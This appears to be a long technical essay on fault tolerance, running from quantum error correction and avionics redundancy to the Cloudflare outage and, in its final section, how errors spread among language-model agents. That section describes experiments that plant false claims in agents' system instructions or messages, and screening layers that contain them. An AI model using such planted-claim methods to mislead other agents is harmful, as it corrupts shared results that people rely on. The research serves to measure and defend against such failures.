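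Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fault Tolerance for Fast Quantum Computing*, found that the machine can keep a measurement result it has already used. If a measurement depends on the uncertain starting values, its result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even in a perfect machine. Reversing that result is equivalent to applying an encoded X to a block that started in |0⟩ + |1⟩, which leaves that state unchanged. The decoder therefore keeps the first result and interprets later measurements to match. The uncertain starting values don't affect any combination of results that carries information.

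Zhou and colleagues proved that one round of checks per operation is enough for a broad class of codes, including the surface code. Below some constant fault rate, the logical error rate of the whole computation falls exponentially with the code distance.

For a logical error to occur, real faults and mistaken corrections must form a connected cluster whose size s is at least proportional to d. The decoder always chooses the most probable explanation, so roughly half of the cluster must consist of real faults, which has a probability of about p^(s/2). The number of possible clusters also grows exponentially with s, but if p is small enough, the total still shrinks as

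(c√p)^s,

where c is a constant that depends on the code and the gates.

The proof assumes local stochastic noise, magic states with few errors, and a fast, exact decoder. It also limits how many positions in a block any one qubit can connect to through transversal gates, because repeated gates could otherwise spread errors too widely.

The older threshold proof required each gate, together with its neighbouring correction steps, to be fault-tolerant on its own. Zhou and colleagues guarantee the final results even though some individual steps are not fault-tolerant. Xu and colleagues reach a similar view by treating circuits as large codes, in which comparisons of check results across a transversal gate are ordinary checks.

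Zhou and colleagues estimate that repeated rounds of checks normally slow encoded operations by a factor of 10 to 100. Their method removes most of this delay for transversal gates but not for lattice surgery. In their simulations with a single round of checks, the logical error rate fell exponentially with code distance for transversal gates but rose for lattice surgery.

### Keeping the decoder fast

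Correlated decoding shifts much of the work to an ordinary computer. Each CNOT connects more blocks, and exact decoding time grows exponentially with the number of encoded qubits, according to Zhang and colleagues. A decoder that reconsidered the whole circuit after every measurement would also process the same syndromes repeatedly.

Wrong readings cause a further difficulty. The fast decoders for surface codes match up pairs of changed check results, so they need each fault to change at most two. Suppose the machine reads a Z check on the control block incorrectly just before a CNOT. This changes three comparisons:

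1. the control block's earlier reading against the wrong one,
2. the wrong reading against the control block's next one,
3. the target block's next reading against the value predicted from both blocks.

*Fast correlated decoding of transversal logical algorithms* (Cain, Bluvstein and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by decoding one encoded result at a time. The method traces the measured quantity backwards through the circuit and uses only the checks along its path. For a Z measurement on the target after the CNOT, the path includes both blocks before the gate but only the target after it. The second comparison is therefore not used, which leaves only two that the wrong reading changes. A standard matching decoder can then decode the result.

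Two results decoded in this way may imply different physical errors in a part of the circuit they share. This does no harm, because the decoder only has to get the encoded results right, not identify every fault. Cain and colleagues proved that the logical error rate still falls exponentially with code distance, without relying on the exact decoder that Zhou and colleagues' proof requires. They also simulated ten surface-code blocks with 14 layers of gates and found a threshold of 0.718%, compared with 0.808% for a single stored qubit.

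Their decoder processed a simulated magic-state factory with distance-25 blocks in under 100 microseconds on a laptop. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* gives the time available on neutral-atom machines as 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds, so this decoder could be fast enough for them. But the paths may branch at every CNOT, and in the worst case the amount of data to decode grows exponentially.

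*Bounded decoding complexity in transversal circuits with magic state injection* (Sieberer and Giudice, 2026) found that T gates help to prevent this growth. Each T gate requires a measurement, and after decoding it the computer can commit to the corrections and leave the syndromes it used out of later calculations. In simulations of random circuits, the average amount of new data per measurement levelled off at a value that did not depend on the number of encoded qubits or the length of the circuit, and that was smaller when T gates were more frequent. The simulations measured the size of the decoding problem, not the running time.

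Zhang and colleagues instead divide the syndromes into fixed windows and decode each window as a whole. An extra encoded ancilla lets the machine postpone the decision about the S gate until enough rounds have accumulated.

### Hardware in 2026

Long computations need a steady supply of working qubits as well as a fast decoder. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (Atom Computing and collaborators, 2026) reports up to 90 rounds of checks on a neutral-atom machine, with lost atoms replaced and new ones loaded during the run. In runs of up to eight rounds, a code with 32 data qubits had a logical error rate of about 0.56% per round for one type of encoded measurement, compared with 0.74% for a code with 16. The experiment tested memory and used no gates between blocks.

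Quantinuum ran a universal fault-tolerant computation on its Helios processor while graphics processors decoded the errors in real time, as Ur Rehman (2026) reports in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% for the same processor.

### When tracing works

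A fault-tolerant machine can handle errors that spread widely, as long as they follow a known path and leave enough evidence in the checks. The number of wrong qubits matters less than the number of separate faults needed to explain them. In a quantum computer, the circuit shows how errors can spread, but a system of AI agents would need a record of which outputs came from which inputs.

Tracing is less effective when a gate does not determine exactly how an error spreads. Cain and colleagues simulated a non-Clifford gate that reverses the sign of the state when three encoded qubits are all 1. An X error before this gate becomes a quantum combination of four error patterns. Joint decoding lowered the logical error rate by a factor of only about 1.5.

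Tracing also fails when errors share a cause outside the circuit's gates. Suppose a stray laser pulse flips qubits 3 and 5 of block B after both CNOTs. B's syndrome is again 110, but A and C show no errors. According to the decoder, the most probable explanation is a single fault on qubit 6, and flipping that qubit completes a logical error.

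## Faults in something that every component shares

A common cause is a single event or shared part that makes several components fail together, such as a laser pulse that flips two qubits of one block at once. Fault-tolerant gadgets don't help against common causes, because they only limit how errors spread through gates. Designers have to make such events rarer or have the components share less.

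### How much correlation the proofs allow

Spencer and colleagues note that the local stochastic noise of the threshold proofs can include correlated faults, as long as any k chosen locations all fail together with probability at most pᵏ. Even a very rare burst of faults can break this rule. Suppose a burst hits 30 neighbouring qubits once in three billion rounds of checks and gives each of them an even chance of a fault. All 30 then fail together with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per round, but the rule with p = 0.1% allows only 10⁻⁹⁰. The noise would satisfy the rule only if p were at least about 24%, far above the surface code's threshold of 1% or less.

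Bursts set a minimum logical error rate. A larger code suppresses ordinary errors exponentially, but if a burst can cover most of the code, logical errors will occur about as often as damaging bursts. The burst rate has the same effect as q, the fault rate of the single voter in von Neumann's formula. Extra copies of the data could not reduce q.

The harm from a shared fault depends on the code. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) analyses events that temporarily raise the error rate across a whole patch of qubits. A repetition code still has a threshold under such noise, although its logical error rate can be much higher. The two-dimensional toric code, a close relative of the surface code, loses its threshold once the raised error rate exceeds the normal threshold. Experiments with repetition codes may therefore understate the danger to codes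 that protect against both X and Z errors.

### Radiation in superconducting chips

Superconducting qubits on a chip share one piece of silicon. When a cosmic ray or gamma ray hits the chip, the energy spreads through it as vibrations, which break up some of the electron pairs that carry current without resistance. The fragments, called quasiparticles, can tunnel through the thin junction inside each qubit and absorb the qubit's energy, so a 1 decays to a 0. On an unprotected chip, the qubits then hold their energy for less than a microsecond, and the errors continue for thousands of rounds of error checks.

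Google's researchers look for high-energy events with long repetition codes, which reach large code distances with few qubits because they correct only one kind of error. In *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), a distance-25 code had a logical error rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per round. A high-energy event kept the rate from falling further, and once the researchers removed the affected data, the rate continued to fall with distance. Such impacts occurred about every ten seconds.

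Google's next chips used gap engineering. Breaking an electron pair takes a different amount of energy in the metal layers on either side of each junction, which creates a barrier that most quasiparticles can't cross. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, ran a distance-29 repetition code on such a chip for 20 billion rounds, or about five and a half hours. Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of two reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 8.4. At higher distances, the rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per round. The earlier trend would have reduced it by another factor of about three million between distances 15 and 29.

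The main reason was six large bursts, roughly one an hour. Each affected about 30 neighbouring qubits and faded over about 0.4 milliseconds. The researchers saw no logical errors at distance 29 itself, but attributed this to lucky guesses by the decoder during the worst bursts. They did not yet know what caused the bursts.

Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, found a likely one. They monitored 60 qubits on the same type of chip for two hours and recorded 101 bursts, about one every 71 seconds. Most were presumably too weak to defeat a long code. Gap engineering had cut the energy loss to about 10 microseconds, which exposed a second kind of correlated error that the first had hidden. The quasiparticles that could no longer cross the junctions still lowered the qubits' frequencies, by up to 3 MHz, for about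 a millisecond. A shift of 1 MHz turns a qubit's phase through a full circle in one microsecond, about the length of a round of checks.

To reduce these phase errors, Kurilovich and colleagues added pulses that flip a qubit halfway through a waiting period, so that the phase it gains in the second half cancels the phase from the first. They tested the change by shifting the frequency of every qubit by 2 MHz. The shift raised the probability that a check detected an error by about 35% with the old circuit and by 5% with the new one. During real impacts, the bursts of failed checks shrank from about a millisecond to about 10 microseconds, which is still around ten rounds of checks. The method may not carry over directly to other codes.

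The hourly bursts probably come from protons and neutrons in cosmic rays. Gap engineering protects well against gamma rays, electrons and muons, which usually deposit less than 1 MeV in the chip, but protons and neutrons can deposit about ten times as much. In *Characterization of Radiation-Induced Errors in Superconducting Qubits Protected with Various Gap-Engineering Strategies*, Pinckney, McJunkin and colleagues (2026) used alpha particles from americium to imitate protons and neutrons. Two gap-engineered chips still had correlated errors, although the qubits recovered in about 100 microseconds, ten times faster than on an unprotected chip. A second difference in gap energy, between the junction and the surrounding metal, shortened the recovery further by drawing quasiparticles away from the junction.

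The refrigerator is another shared part. *Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits* (2026) traces some correlated energy loss to the pulse tube, part of the cooling system. Neither these events nor radiation impacts were visible on two gap-engineered chips. However, the tests measured energy loss, so phase errors like those Kurilovich and colleagues found could still have occurred.

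Software can reduce the remaining damage. *Iterative Decoding of Stabilizer Codes under Radiation-Induced Correlated Noise* (2026) describes a decoder that estimates the density of quasiparticles while it corrects errors. During a burst of quasiparticles, it can treat faults in the affected area as more likely, which lowers the logical error rate.

### Leakage

Leakage also causes correlated errors, even though it starts in a single qubit. Google's qubits have energy levels above the two that represent 0 and 1. A qubit that leaks into one of these levels can stay there for many rounds and disturb every neighbour it interacts with.

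Google's machine clears leakage from the ancillas when it resets them. For the data qubits, it uses an extra operation in each round that moves the leakage to a neighbouring qubit, where a reset can remove it. Google Quantum AI and collaborators compared surface codes with and without this operation. It made little difference at distance 3, but it increased the benefit of going from distance 3 to distance 5 by 35%, while the number of failed checks fell by only 12%. Simply counting errors would therefore have greatly understated the harm from leakage.

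Trapped ions can leak as well. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Potter, 2026) reports an experiment on Quantinuum's Helios processor, with changes to both the circuits and the hardware to reduce leakage. The experiment used colour codes, a family that includes the seven-qubit Steane code, at distances 3, 5 and 7. Each step up in distance reduced the logical error rate by a factor of about 12, compared with about 2 in Google's 2024 surface-code experiment. The lowest rate on Helios was about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ would not yet be visible.

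### Fault-containment regions

Aircraft designers faced the problem of common causes long before quantum processors existed. A flight-control computer usually consists of three or more channels, each a complete computer, and acts on the majority of their outputs. Safety-critical functions typically have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Rushby (2001) explains this figure in *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If 100 different failures could each destroy an aircraft, and none should do so in the life of the fleet, each can occur only about once in a billion hours.

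No test can run long enough to confirm such a low failure rate, so the case for a design depends on multiplying the failure rates of separate channels. To justify this multiplication, engineers divide the machine into fault-containment regions. Lala and Harper, in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994), define one as a group of components that works correctly whatever electrical or logical fault occurs outside it. A fault inside the region also cannot make hardware outside it fail.

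Each region needs its own power supply and clock. Its connections to other regions need enough electrical isolation to withstand a short circuit to the highest voltage in the region. If flooding or a weapon could damage the machine, each region also needs its own enclosure or equipment bay. These measures are impractical for single chips or circuit boards, so a region is usually a whole channel.

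These barriers stop electrical damage but not wrong data, because a broken channel can still send a false value through an intact cable. Lala and Harper therefore put votes at several boundaries. One vote removes bad sensor readings before the calculation, another compares the channels' results, and a third takes place at the actuator that moves the control surface. A majority of channels can also switch off a faulty channel's output.

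Voting works only if all the good channels start from the same inputs, but a faulty channel can prevent this by sending different values to different receivers. Suppose channel A sends 5 to B and 7 to C, and B and C then exchange the values they received. B can't determine whether A sent two different values or C passed on the wrong one. With a fourth channel, D, the three receivers can exchange their values and take a majority. If D also received 7, all three settle on 7. If A is sound and one receiver is faulty, the other two still settle on the correct value. In general, a machine needs 3f + 1 channels to tolerate f faults of this kind.

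NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) draws a further consequence. Components in the same region may share a power line or a circuit board, so any number of failures within one region counts as a single failure. If a spacecraft must survive f failures, it has to spread its critical functions over at least f + 1 regions. NASA also asks designers to list whatever could defeat several regions together, such as:

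- the same software or compiler
- the same hardware design or manufacturing process
- a shared space that a fire or a burst of solar particles could reach
- a shared source of power or clock signals without proper protection

NASA accepts that real designs often contain some of these weaknesses. By 1994, engineers had dealt with independent hardware faults so well that Lala and Harper considered common causes the main reason correctly designed machines of this type still failed.

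### Babbling nodes and bus guardians

Separate regions still have to communicate, and many do so over one shared cable, called a bus. A faulty computer can block the bus by sending too much, even if every value it sends is correct. Engineers call such a computer a babbling node.

The rules for sharing a bus can make it easier for one faulty computer to block the others. On the CAN bus, which is common in cars, the message with the lowest number goes first if several computers try to send at once. A faulty computer that sent low-numbered messages without pause would keep all the others waiting.

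A time-triggered bus instead gives each computer fixed time slots. Every computer knows the schedule, so the designers can settle all conflicts over access in advance. A message's timing identifies its sender, so messages don't need a sender's address, which a faulty computer could use to pass for another. The fixed schedule makes the bus less flexible, but Rushby argues that only this approach makes delivery times predictable enough for safety-critical systems that share a bus.

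But a schedule does not stop a faulty computer from sending at the wrong time. Fault-injection tests showed that a time-triggered system also needs bus guardians. A guardian is a separate device between a computer and the bus that opens the connection only during that computer's slots, blocking anything it sends outside them. The guardian should have its own clock, because with a shared one, a single clock fault could make the computer send at the wrong time and the guardian let the message through. A false value sent in the right slot still passes, so the receivers need votes or other checks on the content.

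### Programs that fail on the same inputs

If all the channels run the same program, a mistake in that program can make them all fail at once. The Space Shuttle's four main flight computers ran the same software. A fifth had the same hardware but ran an independently written program that could take over and bring the crew home.

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the machine runs all the versions and takes the majority result. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, over 300 times less often than a single version. But if one input in 10,000 makes all three fail, the majority is wrong at least that often, and the improvement is at most about tenfold.

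In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and in the worst cases eight versions failed together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the mistakes behind these failures in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). Separate teams are likely to fail on the same cases if some parts of a problem are harder than others.

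Supporters of the method did not welcome the result, and criticized how the experiment had organized the programming. Algirdas Avizienis, the method's best-known advocate, had called it a fundamental conjecture that independent work would keep versions from failing alike. He had also suggested that combining incompletely tested versions might make software cheaper and more reliable. The experiment undermines the second idea in particular, because the calculated gain in reliability that would make up for less testing depends on the versions failing independently.

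Extra versions may still be useful. Les Hatton later argued that developers who can afford several versions should write them, since a group tends to outperform a single program even when its members' failures are correlated. Critics replied that his analysis assumes the advantage grows as the individual versions improve, and that published data cast doubt on this. Course notes from the University of Washington describe the likely benefit as additive rather than multiplicative. That seems fair, and it means that multiplying the versions' failure rates is not a valid way to calculate the group's reliability.

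Cost used to limit the method mainly to safety-critical systems. Boeing's engineers chose three types of processor for the 777's flight-control computers and also planned to use three programming languages, but later settled on one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes new interest now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, although the agents writing them may share a model.

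### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of machines that sit between websites and their visitors, filtering and speeding up traffic. Having so many machines protects the network well against broken hardware, but Cloudflare (2025) describes how one bad file caused failures across it in the company's worst outage since 2019. All times are in UTC.

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a database. Users could already draw on certain underlying tables, and the change let them see those tables' descriptions as well.
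2. An automatic query used such descriptions to build a list of features, the traits from which a machine-learning model judges whether a request comes from a person or a program. The query did not specify which database it meant, so it now returned the same columns more than once.
3. The feature file normally listed about 60 features. The faulty version had more than 200. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubled in size, although these figures imply more than a threefold increase.)
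4. The system produced a new file every five minutes and quickly sent it to every machine on the network.
5. The software that handles traffic on each machine had reserved memory for at most 200 features. In the newer version of this software, the code that checked the limit did not handle the resulting error, and the program crashed. By 11:28, customers' visitors were getting error pages.

Each machine ran its program as written on the same bad input. No component had broken, and nobody had attacked the network. The limit of 200 was a safeguard meant to stop the program from using too much memory, but it turned an oversized file into a complete failure.

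Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of the traffic software to a newer one, and both versions failed on the same file, though in different ways. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use them noticed nothing.

The engineers were also introducing the database change gradually, which is normally a sensible precaution but here made the fault harder to diagnose. A query that ran on an updated part of the database produced a bad file, and one that ran elsewhere produced a good one. Each file went to the whole network, so the network kept failing and recovering. The team at first suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. Once the change reached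 the whole database, every new file was bad.

The failure spread to services that depended on the traffic software, including a data store and a login system. At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by switching these two to an earlier version of the software. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, after confirming that an old file restored service, and by 14:30 they had sent a good file to the whole network. During recovery, a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries overloaded the customer dashboard between 14:40 and 15:30. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

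Cloudflare plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches that can turn off a single feature everywhere. It also plans to stop error reports from overwhelming its machines, because during the outage its debugging systems used so much processing power that they slowed the traffic still getting through.

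## How one agent's mistake spreads through messages and shared context

In the Cloudflare outage, every machine received the same bad file from one source. A group of AI agents can fail together without such a source, because agents read one another's output. If one makes a mistake, the next may build on it, and after a few messages most of the group may rely on a claim that no agent has checked. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists such cascades among six ways these systems fail. Another is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

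### From message to premise

An agent's context may hold instructions, documents, tool results and messages from other agents, all as text. A sentence that another agent made up can therefore look just like one it copied from a reliable document. Even an agent that reasons correctly from the made-up sentence passes the error on in its own words, much as a perfect CNOT gate copies an X error from its control qubit to its target qubit.

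An agent or message that relies on an earlier error is contaminated, even if it never repeats the error. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a falsehood if its output implies the falsehood or if its conclusion would fail without it. If one agent names the wrong version of a software library and another writes code that runs only with that version, the second agent has adopted the error without mentioning it. An agent that mentions a false claim in order to reject it has not adopted it, but automatic scoring can miss this difference. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that counted teammates' errors against agents that were only reporting them.

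*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that receives an error may correct it rather than adopt it, and that it may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one of its own.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a single message. One model wrote a draft answer, and a second model gave the final answer using the draft and its own evidence, such as the relevant documents or the layout of a database. Of the questions the second model answered correctly without the draft, it got 11.1% wrong after seeing it, and as many as 32% depending on the model and task. The researchers examined 82 of these cases, and in 77 the second model had switched to the draft's wrong answer.

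Several precautions failed to prevent this. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, and telling the receiving model to put the evidence first or letting it answer before reading the draft did not solve the problem. Withholding every draft would also do harm, because removing a correct draft lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. The receiving models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, which are more capable than the models in many such experiments but not the strongest of 2026. The senders included GPT-5.4. Stronger senders made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes could still displace correct answers.

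Errors often spread before anyone could notice them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs, many of them from the multi-agent systems Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. The median run had five recorded steps between the origin of the error and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent misunderstood the task and passed the misunderstanding to another, which acted on it. In 90% of the Magentic-One failures, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents had not used it.

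### A threshold for growth

Xie and colleagues borrow a model from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted a particular falsehood by round t. In each round, every contaminated agent whose messages agent i reads has an independent chance β of making it adopt the falsehood. An agent that has already adopted it drops it with probability δ. This gives

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ(t))],

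where the product runs over all agents j that agent i reads.

While the probabilities are small, their products are negligible, and the formula simplifies to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t).

Here s(t) is the list of all the probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and A is the message graph written as a matrix, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the size of A's largest eigenvalue. It is the factor by which repeated multiplication by A eventually makes the numbers grow. Early contamination therefore grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, and the falsehood spreads if

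βρ(A) > δ.

If four agents all read each other, each has three neighbours and ρ(A) is 3. With β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, βρ(A) is 1.11, which is more than forty times δ. Contamination initially grows by a factor of 2.085 per round. If one agent is contaminated at the start, the full formula gives an average of 2.1 contaminated agents after one round, 3.0 after two and 3.6 after three.

Better self-correction alone could not stop this growth. Even if every agent dropped the falsehood after one round (δ = 1), the growth factor would still be 1.11, because agents would pick it up from their neighbours faster than they lost it. With δ at 0.025, β would have to fall below about 0.83% to stop the growth. In this model, a single contaminated neighbour can contaminate an agent, and each additional one raises the risk. In von Neumann's restoring stage, by contrast, the correct inputs to a majority gate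 outvote a single wrong one.

The values of β and δ come from an experiment with five agents, not four. Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each arrangement. The values of ρ(A) below follow from the message graphs.

| Arrangement of five agents | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
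| All read each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Star: one hub exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

Agents have no reason to doubt a meaningless codeword, so the experiment measures repetition more than belief. The fitted β also varies with the arrangement, so it isn't a fixed property of the agents. For a four-agent team built with the AutoGen framework, where a false claim spread instead of a codeword, the fit gave β = 0.26 and δ = 0.10. At those values, contamination would grow by a factor of 1.68 per round, slower than with the codeword but still well above the threshold.

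### Why a chain escapes the formula

The last row of the table shows that this threshold can fail to predict spread. In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. Multiplying by A moves an error one place along, and after five multiplications the error has left the chain. ρ(A) is therefore zero and the formula predicts no growth, but the codeword still reached 92% of the agents.

The spectral radius describes self-reinforcing growth, which requires a loop in the message graph. But an error can ruin the result without growing if it reaches the agent that writes the final answer. In a chain where each handoff passes the error on with probability 0.92, it gets through four handoffs about 72% of the time. Checking only βρ(A) would miss this risk because the chain has no loop.

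Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid the problem by adding up the effects along every path an error can take. They treat each call to an agent as a separate point, so even a discussion of several rounds becomes a one-way network. Let W record how strongly a change in one output affects each output that directly depends on it. The total effect is then

I + W + W² + … + W^L,

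where W² covers paths of two steps, W³ paths of three, and L is the length of the longest path. The sum is finite, so no threshold is needed. The damage also depends on where the error enters and which output counts as the final answer, so the same message graph can be safe for one error and dangerous for another.

They estimated W by planting errors and measuring how each agent's output changed, then predicted how susceptible whole systems would be. Their predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. Stronger models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, served only as reference judges.

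### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a false but plausible notice about a data source into the first agent's system instructions, the standing text that guides its behavior. The error reached every agent in every run in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% of agents in the sixth, LangChain.

The error's route depended on the message graph. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it reached all the workers once the orchestrator at the hub had adopted it. Where all agents read a shared conversation, it spread in three steps or fewer. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

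These figures are close to a worst case. Models are trained to follow their system instructions, so the first agent was almost certain to adopt the error and state it confidently. The experiment shows how far an error spreads when the first agent is fully committed to it, but not how often ordinary mistakes spread.

In a star network, where workers communicate through a central hub, an error spreads much further if it starts in the hub. An error planted in the hub infected 100% of the agents in both CrewAI and LangGraph, while one planted in a worker infected 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The hub's errors go straight to the workers, whereas a worker's error must first pass through the hub, which can filter it out.

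Correcting an error later also leaves more work to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, the group had produced one round of contaminated output on average. By the sixth step, it had produced almost four. Later work, such as code written to fit a wrong assumption, may depend on any of that output. These averages don't measure how often late corrections fail.

Another set of tests placed the false claim in an ordinary message. When the claim was simply inserted, it rarely reached the final result, and in most settings it almost never did. When it was presented as authoritative, it reached the final result in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks and in roughly a third to a half of runs in CrewAI.

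This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' finding that the label on a draft made no difference. One possible reason is that their draft answered the question the second model was working on, so the model had to consider it whatever its label. The inserted claims were additions to the task that agents could ignore, and apparent authority gave agents a reason to consider them. A single value of β cannot describe a team, because β also depends on the claim and how the message presents it.

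Xie and colleagues compare frameworks, not models, so their results do not show whether stronger agents would resist errors better. The experiments with Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and other newer models suggest that stronger agents would still adopt some errors, but the experiments covered only one handoff.

### Detection without blocking

To contain these errors, Xie and colleagues built a screening layer that intercepts every message between agents. The layer splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It also keeps a provenance graph, which shows where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it.

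- A claim that follows from confirmed ones passes.
- A claim that contradicts them goes back to its author, along with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message.
- A claim that does neither is uncertain. The lightest setting forwards it with a warning, the middle one checks it against outside sources if it comes from a hub, and the strictest always checks it.

The three settings kept the error out of the final result in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs, compared with 32% when each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. The strictest setting used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as self-review. Its results also varied, and for one type of task and attack in LangGraph it kept the error out in only 45% of runs. The screening layer used GPT-4o-mini, and a much smaller classifier made the first comparison.

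The researchers then removed one part of the strictest version at a time. Without splitting messages into claims, it contained the error in 40.0% of runs, and without detection, in 14.4%. With detection but no blocking, it contained the error in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence, because the false claims it identified still entered the next agent's context.

Blocking whole messages has a different drawback, because it can contain an error by stopping the work. A guardrail that replaced suspicious messages with a placeholder often did this. It kept the error out of about 75% to 83% of runs, depending on the type of task, but only 5% to 21% of runs completed the task safely. With the strictest screening layer, 88% to 99% of runs completed the task safely, because it removed or rewrote single claims and let the rest through.

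The effect also appears in the growth model. In the AutoGen team, strict screening reduced β from 0.26 to 0.05, with δ fitted as zero. This left βρ(A) at 0.15, still above the threshold, so contamination could grow by about 15% per round. But the task ended before it spread far, and the share of contaminated agents at the end fell from 76% to 8%. Slow growth may therefore be good enough for a team with a fixed number of rounds.

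### Showing later stages the original problem

A screening layer needs a reliable record of facts to check claims against. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler remedy, which is to give later agents enough information to work out the answer themselves.

Their pipeline solved arithmetic word problems with four agents in sequence. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the answer and the fourth formatted it. Only the first agent saw the problem, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. The researchers then planted one fault, a false intermediate step with a wrong final answer, in the first agent's output.

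With Qwen3-14B, the pipeline solved 68 of 120 problems without the fault and 25 with it. Its retention, the ratio of the second number to the first, was 0.368. When the researchers also showed the original problem to the three later agents, a step they call re-grounding, the pipeline solved 104 problems without the fault and 72 with it, so retention rose to 0.692.

Re-grounding also makes the prompts longer, and perhaps any extra text would have helped. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, which removed the content but kept the number of word slots the same.

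| Model | Retention, problem not shown | Retention, problem shown | Retention, all words blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.368 | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.289 | 0.711 | 0.247 |
| Phi-4 | 0.230 | 0.707 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.667 | 0.957 | 0.370 |

Blanking the problem scores lower in the last column than not showing it, mostly because that column divides by the re-grounded pipeline's higher fault-free score. Qwen3-14B solved 23 problems with the text blanked (0.221 in that column) and 25 with no problem shown. Retention rose on all four models as the researchers restored the words a quarter at a time, so the benefit came from the content of the problem.

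Most of the gain came from the agent directly after the fault. Showing the problem to that agent alone raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 64 and used about 60 extra tokens per problem, in a pipeline that used about 917. Showing it to the third agent as well raised the number to 72, and including the fourth made no difference. Once an agent has replaced the false premise with a correct one, the agents after it mostly receive good input.

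Passing on more messages did not have the same effect. In another version, each agent received the output of every earlier stage, beginning with the faulty message, but not the original problem. Adding the original problem to this history raised accuracy on all four models, as before. But when agents already had the problem, adding the history made no detectable difference on three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. A longer context therefore doesn't protect agents from a mistake if everything in it derives from that mistake.

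The same applies to an agent that checks the others' work. Bu and colleagues added an inspector and varied whether it could see the problem. When it could, accuracy under the fault was 36 to 61 percentage points higher, depending on the model. An inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no result on either Qwen model. Like von Neumann's voter, a checker also adds faults of its own. Without access to the problem, the inspector lowered the accuracy of a fault-free pipeline by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama.

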